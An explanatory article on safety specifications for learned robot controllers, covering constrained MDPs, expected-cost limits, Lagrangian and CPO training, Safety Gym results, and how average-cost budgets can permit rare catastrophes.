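# Safety specifications for learned robot control: expected-cost limits, worst-case criteria and temporal-logic constraints

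## What is a safety specification for a learned controller?

A robot controller is the program that reads a robot's sensors, often a hundred times a second, and controls what its motors do next. Engineers have traditionally derived such programs from equations of the robot's motion, but many now train them by reinforcement learning. During training, the program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to score higher. The score reflects safety only if someone designs it to, so a learned controller also needs a safety specification, which is a precise statement of what counts as safe. The three main kinds are a limit on the average amount of harm, a requirement on the worst case, and a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen always, eventually or never.

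### States, rewards and costs

The usual mathematical model of the robot's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it as a list of five things, (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states that the robot and its surroundings can be in. For a warehouse delivery robot, a state might record its position, speed and load, and where the nearest people are. A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action ("Markov" means nothing earlier affects those probabilities). The reward r is a number the robot receives at each step, say one point per metre of progress towards the delivery point. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

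A policy is a rule that assigns to each state a probability for each action. In a learned controller the policy is a neural network. One complete run of the robot under a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and a run that ends is an episode. The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards, each shrunk by one factor of γ for every step it lies in the future:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

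With γ = 0.99, a reward received 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of the same reward received now. The state transitions, given by P, are random, and the policy's actions often are too, so one policy can produce many different trajectories. Standard training therefore aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of G over those trajectories.

To specify safety, the designer assigns each step a cost in addition to its reward. The cost is zero for harmless behaviour and positive for unsafe behaviour, and the designer sets a limit d on the total. The costs are added up separately and are not subtracted from the reward.

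Take a warehouse robot with a budget of 25 cost units per trip, no discounting, and three candidate policies:

| Policy | Cost of a trip | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 on every trip | 10 |
| B | 0 on 90% of trips, 100 on 10% (scraped shelves) | 0.10 × 100 = 10 |
| C | 0 on 99% of trips, 1,000 on 1% (a person is hit) | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 |

### A test that policies pass or fail

A safety specification is a test that each policy either passes or fails. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) writes this test as a function f that takes a whole policy π and returns a number; the policy is admissible if f(π) ≤ 0. Training searches for the highest expected return among admissible policies, so greater speed or throughput cannot make up for failing the test. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep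 Reinforcement Learning* that separating the test from the task is useful in practice, because a rule against striking a human applies whatever the robot is meant to build.

An expected-cost limit requires the average total cost of a policy's trajectories to stay within a set limit. A worst-case criterion evaluates a policy on its worst trajectory, or under the worst model of the world in a stated set, and becomes a pass-or-fail test once the designer sets a minimum acceptable result. A temporal-logic formula tests each trajectory for a pattern of events, such as never entering an aisle while a person is in it. A policy passes if all its trajectories satisfy the formula, or if they satisfy it with some required probability.

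Expected-cost limits and worst-case criteria have a common history in reinforcement learning. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) observed that maximising expected return need not prevent rare, large losses, and sorted the alternatives that researchers had proposed since the 1970s into four groups. Worst-case criteria maximise the return in the worst scenario, however unlikely. Risk-sensitive criteria combine the expected return with a measure of risk, such as the variance of the return or the probability of reaching an error state, weighted by a parameter. Constrained criteria maximise return while keeping other expected quantities within bounds. A residual group borrows measures from finance. Constrained criteria have since become the prevalent formalism, according to Kushwaha and colleagues.

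Temporal logic is not in that classification because it came from computer science. Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic in 1977, and computer scientists used it to state what a program must do and to check that the program does it. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), Maler and Nickovic extended it to continuously varying signals in 2004, Kress-Gazit and colleagues were generating robot controllers from formulas by 2009, and learned policies came later. Research on temporal logic is still somewhat separate from research on numerical constraints. Wachi and colleagues, for example, compare seven numerical forms of safety constraint in detail and mention temporal logic only among the formulations they leave out of the comparison.

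### Why a penalty in the reward is not enough

Most roboticists discourage harm by subtracting points for it in the reward, then train as usual. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes discouraged behaviours as "almost universally implemented as penalties". A typical current example is the reward table in *HLO-AMP* (2026), for a robot that walks and handles objects. It gives a weight of +10 to the task, +5 per step for staying up and running, −0.5 to a slipping foot, and −10 to contact forces above 6,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 600 kilograms. Nobody can work out from the −10 how many such impacts per hour the trained robot will have, which is why a separate test is needed.

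Ray and colleagues state that, in general, designers have no invertible map they could check before training to get from the desired level of safety to the correct penalty. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. They add that even a penalty that gives a safe policy at the end of training does nothing to keep the robot safe during training.

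A single-decision example, adapted from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), shows that a penalty in the reward can carry no information about the level a constraint requires. A robot chooses between a fast aisle and a slower, safer one that earns 1 point less reward. The designer wants it to take the slow aisle on at least half of its trips, and adds a penalty w for taking the fast one. The best policy always takes the fast aisle if w is below 1 and always takes the slow aisle if w is above 1. At exactly 1, every mixture of the two earns the same reward, so the reward gives the robot no reason to choose an even split. The critical value would still be 1 if the designer had asked for 90% of trips.

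In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved more broadly that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, which a reward expresses if it makes exactly those policies the best. Suppose a robot faces two choices, each between actions 1 and 2, and the only unacceptable policy picks action 2 both times. A reward that makes the other three policies tie for best must make the two actions equally good at each choice, so the unacceptable policy ties as well. This task becomes expressible if acceptable policies need only beat the unacceptable one and need not tie with each other, but the paper shows that some other tasks still cannot be expressed.

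In practice, designers find penalties by trial and error, which is slow. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) report in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that controllers for legged robots often have ten or more reward terms and that tuning the weights often takes several months. Each trial is a training run that takes hours to days, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *ECO*, a paper on energy-saving humanoid walking. Limits are easier to set because they have physical units. Some, such as joint-angle limits, can be taken directly from the robot's description file, as Kim and colleagues point out.

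The effective penalty may differ from the number in the table. Some training schemes enforce constraints by ending the episode with a probability that rises with the violation. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* explains that this probability scales down penalties along with rewards, so breaking a constraint also reduces the robot's other penalties, to zero when termination is certain.

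The best evidence on how much safety hand-tuned penalties require comes from driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) converts published reward functions into kilometres per collision, using the nine papers that gave enough detail. For each function, it computes the return of a car that stays parked, one that completes its trip, and one that crashes halfway. Seven of the nine score the crash above staying parked. For the other two, there is a crash rate above which parking becomes the better choice. (If parking earns 0, a completed trip 1 and a crash −99, that rate is one crash in 100 trips.) Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would score better than parking for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American 16- or 17-year-old, based on a rough estimate of that driver's collision rate. These are research prototypes,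 not products, and one was written for a racing game, where the comparison is unfair. Still, all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the learned behaviour looked satisfactory, and it is hard to see how that procedure would bring the penalty into line with the harm.

A lenient crash penalty can be defended on the grounds that the car crashes constantly early in training, and a realistic penalty would teach it not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues accept this problem and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, although someone still has to decide what that value is.

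For one kind of goal the right penalty can be calculated. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats unsafe states as traps in which the robot receives −C at every step for ever, and asks how large C must be for every safe action to beat every unsafe one. Assume that an unsafe action leads to a trap within H steps, that a safe action leaves the robot able to stay safe indefinitely, and that rewards lie between r_min and r_max. The unsafe action can then earn at most r_max for H steps before the penalties begin, while the safe one earns at least r_min for ever. Comparing the two sums gives

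$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 100, any C above about 1.73 is enough. *ROSARL* (2023) derives a penalty for a related aim, minimizing the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Both penalties are meant to make the controller as safe as possible. Neither result gives the penalty a designer would need to get as much work done as possible while keeping average cost within 25 units per trip.

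*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues for constraints across deep learning generally, but accepts that a penalty may well be the better tool for a soft preference. Its objection is to using penalties for non-negotiable requirements. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes such a requirement while looking like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change that others can contest.

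Counting harm separately from reward does not solve every problem, though. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which a robot must reach a goal without ever touching a bad state. One route always passes through a bad state for a single step. The other avoids bad states unless the robot slips, which leaves it stuck in one for ever. The second route is better, since the first never succeeds. Let the discount factor γ be 0.8, the goal be worth +1, and each step in a bad state lose r points. Being stuck for ever then loses r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r points. If the chance of slipping is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.5r on the second route and r on the first, and any r above 0.16 makes the robot choose correctly. If the chance is 0.3, the second route's expected loss rises to 1.5r, and no penalty works, because a larger r only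 makes that route look worse.

The same count causes the same problem when it is used as a constraint. If each step in a bad state has a cost of 1, discounted in the same way, the first route has an expected cost of 1 and the second 1.5, so any budget that allows the second route, which is better, also allows the first. Assigning a cost only to the first contact would fix this, but the cost would then depend on whether contact has already happened, so the robot's state would have to record this.

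## What does a limit on expected cost promise?

Once a designer has chosen a cost and a budget, the robot's task becomes a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. This is an ordinary MDP with a second running total. Write c(s, a) for the cost of taking action a in state s, and let E stand for the average over the trajectories that a policy π produces. Training then has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

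A designer can give each kind of harm its own cost and budget. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also list constraints that limit the average cost per step, or the probability that the total goes over budget. The choice matters because discounting gives less weight to late harm as well as late reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.995, a collision at step 1,000 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start.

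The limit guarantees fairly little about any single trip. Costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality the chance that a trip's cost is x or more is at most d/x, where d is the limit. With a limit of 25, up to a quarter of trips can have a cost of 100, or up to 2.5% can have a cost of 1,000.

A very small budget gives a much stronger guarantee. If each unsafe step costs 1, costs are not discounted, and the budget is 0.01, then at most 1% of episodes contain an unsafe step. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) uses this reasoning to turn a required probability of staying safe into an expected-cost limit that a standard algorithm can handle. With a discount factor γ, the budget has to shrink to δγ^T to keep the failure probability over T steps to at most δ. For a 1% failure probability over 1,000 steps at γ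 = 0.995, the budget is about 0.00007.

### A shortcut and a safe route

Suppose a warehouse robot chooses between two routes on each trip. The safe route has a return of 5 and a cost of 0, and the shortcut has a return of 10 and a cost of 100. Expected cost per trip must not exceed 25. If the robot takes the shortcut on a fraction p of its trips, its expected return is 5 + 5p and its expected cost is 100p. Return rises with p, and p can be at most 0.25, so the best policy takes the shortcut on a quarter of trips and has an expected return of 6.25.

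This policy has to be random. A robot that always does the same thing can earn only 5, because taking the shortcut every time breaks the budget. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP may not, as *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) notes. For long-run average costs, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K constraints some optimal policy randomises in at most K states, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a similar result for discounted totals. A robot with one budget therefore needs to randomise in at most one state.

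A single coin toss may be enough. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that, for long-run averages in a world where every state is reachable from every other, a single random draw at the start can choose among a few deterministic policies. In the warehouse, this would mean that a quarter of the robots take the shortcut on every trip and the rest never do. The expected average cost is still 25, but each robot that takes the shortcut averages four times the budget.

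The best policy also has an expected cost equal to the limit, unless the limit is too loose to matter, which here means 100 or more. Lowering the expected cost from 25 to 24 brings no benefit under this specification and reduces the reward by 0.05. A designer who sets d = 25 should therefore expect an average cost of about 25, not one well below it. In this example, a quarter of trips cost 100, which is the largest share that Markov's inequality allows when the expected cost is 25.

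### Counting visits instead of choosing actions

A longer task is harder to solve, because changing what the robot does in one state changes how often it reaches the others. If a third policy averages the action probabilities of two others, state by state, its return is generally not the average of their returns. The standard remedy is to describe a policy by where the robot spends its time. The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the robot spends in state s taking action a:

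$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

Expected return is then a weighted sum of the rewards, with these shares as weights, and expected cost is a weighted sum of the costs. The CMDP becomes a linear program, a problem in which the objective and every constraint are linear:

$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,$$

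$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a') \quad\text{for every } s$$

μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The last line requires the time spent in a state to equal the starts there plus the arrivals. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the equivalent rule for episodes of fixed length. Dividing each ρ(s, a) by the total for its state recovers the policy from the solution. If the shares for the shortcut and the other route at the warehouse junction are in the ratio 1 to 3, the robot takes the shortcut with probability 0.25.

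Solving this program requires the transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair. A legged robot with 12 joints, each rounded to 10 positions, has 10¹² postures, even without counting speeds. The linear program is therefore practical only for small problems with known transition probabilities, and its main use for learned controllers is in proofs.

### The multiplier

Neural-network methods rely on the Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective at a price λ per unit of cost:

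$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

For a fixed multiplier λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. For any policy within the budget, L equals the policy's return plus a bonus of λ times the unused budget, so the maximum of L is an upper bound on the best return achievable within the budget. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best achievable return.

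In the shortcut example, L = 5 + 25λ + p(5 − 100λ). If λ is below 0.05, the bracket is positive, so the best choice is p = 1 and the bound is 10 − 75λ. If λ is above 0.05, the best choice is p = 0 and the bound is 5 + 25λ. The two lines meet at λ = 0.05, where the bound is 6.25. This equals the true optimum, so the gap is zero. The multiplier at this point is also the value of one more unit of budget, which lets the robot take the shortcut on another 1% of trips and earn 0.05 more.

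Randomising closes the gap between the best return within the budget and the lowest bound. If the robot had to always use the same route, the best return within the budget would be 5, while the lowest bound would still be 6.25.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for CMDPs in general, with continuous states and actions, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). In the proof, averaging the occupancy measures of the best policy for a budget of 10 and the best policy for a budget of 30 gives the occupancy measure of a third policy. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so the third policy's return and cost are the averages of the other two policies' values. The best return for a budget of 20 is therefore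 at least midway between the other two returns. This makes the curve of best return against budget concave, and a classical theorem then implies that the gap is zero. The proof assumes that the transition probabilities are known and fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example with uncertain probabilities in which the gap is positive.

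A neural network cannot represent every policy. According to Paternain and colleagues, if it can come within ε of any policy in every state, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). They tested this on a small grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved each step exactly, but it grew as they made the policy coarser. With the coarsest policy, the agent failed to learn the task.

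They also concede that most networks in common use are not flexible enough for the theorem, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A CMDP may, for example, require a robot to pass a pillar on the left three times in four and on the right otherwise. A single bell curve over steering angles cannot represent that policy, because it puts much of its probability on angles that steer into the pillar.

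A zero gap also does not guarantee that training with the right multiplier yields the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that, given the theorem, a constrained problem looks no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning plus a search for the multiplier. But at λ = 0.05, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, as in the earlier example of the two aisles.

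Suppose each round of training finds the best policy for the current multiplier λ, then changes λ by η times the excess cost. When λ is below 0.05, the best policy always takes the shortcut and is 75 over budget, so λ rises by 75η. When λ is above 0.05, the best policy never takes the shortcut and is 25 under budget, so λ falls by 25η. Each rise is three times as large as each fall, so training ends up alternating, with about one shortcut round for every three safe ones. Averaged over rounds, the robot takes the shortcut the correct 25% of the time. But no single round produces the correct policy, so a designer who deploys the last one gets an expected cost of either 100 or 0.

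### Training a neural network under a budget

Lagrangian methods apply this idea to a network that changes a little at a time. In an example from OpenAI's *safety gym* page, a self-driving car earns money for trips and pays fines for collisions. The designer picks the collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine to meet it.

The two standard versions build on trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which are general training methods that keep each change to the policy small. One round of TRPO-Lagrangian or PPO-Lagrangian goes like this:

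1. Run the current policy and record rewards and costs.
2. Estimate, for each action taken, how much better or worse than usual it was for later reward, and separately for later cost.
3. Change the network slightly to favour actions with a high reward estimate minus λ times the cost estimate.
4. Raise λ if the average cost per episode was over budget, and lower it, though never below zero, if it was under.

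Paternain and colleagues analyse an idealised form of this loop, in which every round trains the policy to nearly the best for the current λ. They show that the bound then converges to near the true optimum. Practical versions take only a small policy step per round, and their proofs assume that λ changes much more slowly than the policy. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the end of training, not to the policies produced before it.

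*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) aims to cover those policies too. At each update, its method, CPO, uses data from the current policy to predict how a small change would affect return and cost. It picks the change with the largest predicted gain in return that keeps the predicted cost within d and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy below a limit δ. To make this tractable, CPO treats return and cost as linear and the divergence as quadratic. This gives a small problem that it can solve exactly, computing a new multiplier each time instead of carrying one over from the previous update. It then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the limits. If no step within the divergence limit can bring the predicted cost within d, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost.

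The guarantee is a bound on how far one exact update can overshoot:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing the next action with the new policy. The experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, so the bound multiplies ε by about 5,600. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted total above 200. With a budget of 10, the bound exceeds that maximum once ε is above about 0.034, and it then excludes no policy. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never breaks the budget, but they judged its steps too small for practical use.

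They knew their approximations could fail and added a safety margin. A second network predicted the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and in most tasks they added this prediction to the cost.

In simulations, a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid ran in circles wider than the safe zone or collected apples among bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. In one task, the Lagrangian ant stayed roughly within budget until it learned to run, around iteration 350, and then its cost spiked before the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 avoided violations in the simplest environments but could badly reduce the return. Fixed penalties did worse. For the ant running in circles, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 the ant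 never learned to earn any reward.

### What Safety Gym found in 2019

Two years later, Achiam worked with Ray and one other colleague on a larger test that reversed this ranking. They built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a point robot, a small car or a four-legged "Doggo" moves to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. Depending on the task, it must avoid hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving "gremlins". The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a route. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, any step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost, and the cost limit was 25.

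The table gives their averages over all 18 constrained tasks at the end of training, as percentages of unconstrained PPO's result. Excess cost is the amount over budget per episode, and cost rate is the cost per step over all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO, unconstrained | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
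| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

CPO exceeded the cost limit on nearly all the tasks, which Ray and colleagues attribute to its approximation errors. The Lagrangian methods roughly met the limit but lost most of the return. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian kept 0% of the return and TRPO-Lagrangian kept 5.4%, so those robots met the limit mainly because they had learned to do almost nothing. CPO's excess cost on these tasks was 106.5%, slightly worse than with no constraint.

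The comparison isn't quite fair to CPO, because the 2019 version left out the failure-predicting network. Each task also had only three training runs, with hand-tuned settings. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that CPO's theorem describes what a trained network will do.

All these methods learn only from the current policy's recent experience, so they have to keep having unsafe interactions to learn about them, as Ray and colleagues point out. Even the more cautious algorithms incurred costs during training at about a quarter of the unconstrained rate.

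Later work improved the Lagrangian methods rather than CPO. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) describes a fix from control engineering for the swings in the shortcut example. The usual multiplier sums past violations. Adding a term for the current violation damps the swings, and another term for how fast the cost is changing can prevent overshoot. OpenAI has since archived the Safety Gym code, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym* page. Newer studies use a successor called Safety-Gymnasium, and some of them measure the worst trajectories as well as the average.

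### The argument for constraints as the standard

Ray and colleagues published Safety Gym in November 2019 to support their proposal that constrained reinforcement learning become the standard formalism for safe exploration, meaning learning by trial and error without unacceptable harm. Much of their case was the argument already described, that the designer should specify safety separately from the task. They added that constraints match engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. They also argued that safety requirements generally have a point beyond which reducing the unwanted behavior further makes no useful difference, and that a budget expresses this naturally. They cited several earlier studies as evidence that the methods scale to neural networks and complex robots.

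The saturation argument is convincing for costs such as motor wear, but less so for collisions with people, where few designers would be indifferent between 25 and 5. The scaling claim went further than the evidence supported, given the same paper's results on the Doggo tasks.

Ray and colleagues rejected approaches that require a minimum return, limit its variance or apply a risk measure to it. They argued that these all rely on a single reward and so mix up safety with performance. A very low return could mean that the robot hit someone, or only that it delivered nothing. The same objection applies to the worst-case criteria in García and Fernández's survey, which are based on the worst return. Paternain and colleagues object that worst-case criteria generally give policies too conservative for the average situation and make the trade-off between safety and performance hard to control.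 Ray and colleagues also rejected the rule that a robot should never enter a state it cannot leave, because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

None of this is an objection to applying a worst-case or risk measure to the cost alone. Ray and colleagues note that the CMDP framework can be extended to limit the probability of a high total cost, or the average cost of the worst trajectories. Their argument supports tracking harm separately, but gives no particular reason to summarise it by its average. The average is convenient mainly because it keeps the problem linear in the occupancy measure.

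The 2019 paper also takes up a more basic criticism, that constraints only move the specification problem. Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it can make the robot unsafe, just as a mistake in the reward can. Ray and colleagues replied that algorithms can learn costs from human feedback, as they already learn rewards. They conjectured that a learned rule about what not to do would carry over to new tasks better than a learned reward. They did not test either claim experimentally.

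The criticism seems right, if limited, and Safety Gym illustrates it. Its experiments weight every kind of unsafe interaction equally and put them all under one budget, so nudging a vase for one step counts as much as being hit by a gremlin. A budget of 25 has a definite meaning only if that equivalence is acceptable. Achiam later wrote that the benchmark's hazards are crude versions of real ones and that it is "not useful for evaluating the safety of a system aimed at deployment". He argued that AI researchers need the methods of fields such as nuclear and aerospace engineering for that evaluation, because hazard analysis in those fields produces the requirements that a constraint would then enforce.

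## How can a policy meet the limit and still cause rare catastrophes?

An expected-cost limit compares a single number with the budget. That number averages over trips, kinds of harm, starting conditions and time, and any of these averages can obscure a catastrophe.

### Trips, harms, starting conditions and time

The three warehouse policies described earlier all have an average cost of 10, so all three pass a budget of 25, including policy C, which hits a person on 1% of trips. A policy could hit people more often than C and still pass. Markov's inequality caps the rate only at the budget divided by the cost of hitting a person, which here is 2.5% of trips. A policy that hits a person exactly that often, and does no other harm, has an average cost of 25, so the bound cannot be tightened. At 200 trips a day, the robot would hit an average of five people a day. To lower the bound to one trip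 in a million, the designer would have to raise the cost of hitting a person to 25 million or cut the budget to 0.001. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects to limits on totals because they accept violations up to the allowed amount, which often makes them unsuitable for safety-critical work.

Training can push a policy towards the limit, because the best policy takes the risks that gain the most reward per unit of expected cost. Suppose that cutting close to the shelves gains 1 extra point of reward per trip and causes a scrape, with a cost of 100, on one trip in four. Taking blind corners at full speed gains 2 extra points and hits a person, with a cost of 1,000, on one trip in 40. Each habit adds 25 to the expected cost, so the limit allows only one, and the best policy speeds round the corners. The designer meant the costs to express that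 an injury is ten times as bad as a scrape, but the algorithm uses them to trade one injury for ten avoided scrapes. A separate limit on injuries prevents this trade, but the designer then has to decide what rate of injuries to accept.

The expected cost also averages over starting conditions. Wachi and colleagues define it over starting states drawn from a fixed distribution, and Safety Gym draws a new layout for every episode. Suppose 95% of a robot's trips start in quiet aisles and have an expected cost of 5, while the other 5% start during a shift change and have an expected cost of 400. The overall average is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 400 = 24.75, which is within budget. Yet the people present at shift changes face 16 times the budgeted cost, which could mean a collision on 40% of those trips. If the warehouse later schedules 20% of trips at shift changes, the average rises to 84 with the same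 policy.

Discounting also makes late harm count for little. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1,000 at step 500 counts as 1,000 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 6.6. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second reaches step 500 after ten seconds. A policy that hits a person on every trip stays within a budget of 25 if the collision happens at step 368 or later and the policy does no other harm.

Removing the discount solves this for trips of limited length, but a plain sum still doesn't reflect how the unsafe steps are spaced. A robot that enters a hazard zone 25 times for one step each has the same total as one that stays in it for 25 steps in a row. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes measuring the expected maximum number of consecutive unsafe steps, which would be 1 for the first robot and 25 for the second.

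### Charging for the failure itself

An expected-cost limit can guard against many catastrophes if the cost is better chosen than in these examples. For instance, an undiscounted cost of 1 per unsafe step with a budget of 0.01 keeps the probability of a violation at or below 1%.

Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps can be much stricter than the designer intended. If a robot enters a forbidden zone on 1% of trips and stays there for 50 steps each time, it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per trip. That is 50 times the limit of 0.01, although the robot meets the requirement to enter the zone on no more than 1% of trips.

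Applying the cost only once per trip removes this slack. If a failure ends the trip, or leads to a state the robot can never leave, and the only cost is 1 at the moment of failure, then the total is 1 on trips with a failure and 0 on all others. Without discounting, the expected cost therefore equals the probability of failure. If the failure is hitting a person, policy C has an expected cost of 0.01, so it violates any limit below 0.01. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) used this idea in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, first published in 2005. They defined risk as the probability of entering an error state, wrote it as a cumulative return, and looked for good policies whose risk stayed below a threshold chosen by the user. They tested this on a feed tank with random inflows, upstream of a distillation column.

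A limit on average cost can therefore restrict rare catastrophes if the designer can identify the failure from the robot's state, gives it its own budget and does not discount. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a robot that fails at step 500 on every trip has an expected cost of 0.0066, which stays within a budget of 0.01. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* that a limit on discounted visits to unsafe states bounds only a discounted probability of violation.

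They also warn against using negative costs. If each safe step has a cost of -0.01 and an unsafe step has a cost of 1, then 100 safe steps cancel the cost of one violation. They propose lowering the threshold by the largest total credit that later steps could add.

### A cost built to limit a probability

A humanoid robot that leans too far for a moment may recover, so the trip doesn't end and the cost can recur. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a cost for this case. The designer wants every state of an episode, from step 0 to step T, to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The cost of a state s is

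$$c(s) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\delta}{T+1} & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe} \\[6pt] -\dfrac{\delta}{T+1} & \text{if } s \text{ is safe} \end{cases}$$

and the budget is zero. Their humanoid episodes last ten seconds at 50 decisions a second, so take 500 states and let δ be 1%. Each safe state then earns a credit of 0.00002. An episode with no violation totals −0.01, and an episode with one unsafe state totals 0.99. It takes 99 safe episodes to pay for one unsafe one, which is a failure rate of exactly 1%. The credits in one episode add up to at most 0.01, so they can never cancel a violation in the same episode.

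Without discounting, this requirement is the same as Paternain and colleagues' budget of δ on the number of unsafe steps. Their proof that some policy can meet the limit assumes that there is a much safer policy that fails with probability at most δ/(T + 1), which here is one episode in 50,000.

Mestres and colleagues found that training worked better with a discount factor below 1, and they calculated what this does to the guarantee. A policy that meets the limit now fails with probability at most δκ, where

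$$\kappa = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}$$

For 500 states, κ is about 1.3 at γ = 0.999 and about 30 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, a designer who asks for a 1% failure rate is guaranteed only that the rate won't exceed 30%. A policy can reach 30% if all its violations come at the last step, but only 0.2% if they all come at the first step.

The paper also corrects the constant δ/(T + 1) by dividing it by κ. This restores the 1% guarantee for violations at any time, but a robot whose violations all come at the first step is then allowed to fail in only about one episode in 15,000. Mestres and colleagues report that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety their robots achieved.

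Without a discount, any policy that meets the limit on cost also meets the limit on probability, but a policy can meet the probability limit and still break the cost limit. If each violation lasts 50 steps, an unsafe episode totals 49.99, and it takes 4,999 safe episodes at −0.01 each to offset it. The cost limit therefore allows failures on only 0.02% of episodes when the designer asked for 1%. Some of the policies it rejects may perform the task better. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove that constraining the probability directly gives a better trade-off between return and safety.

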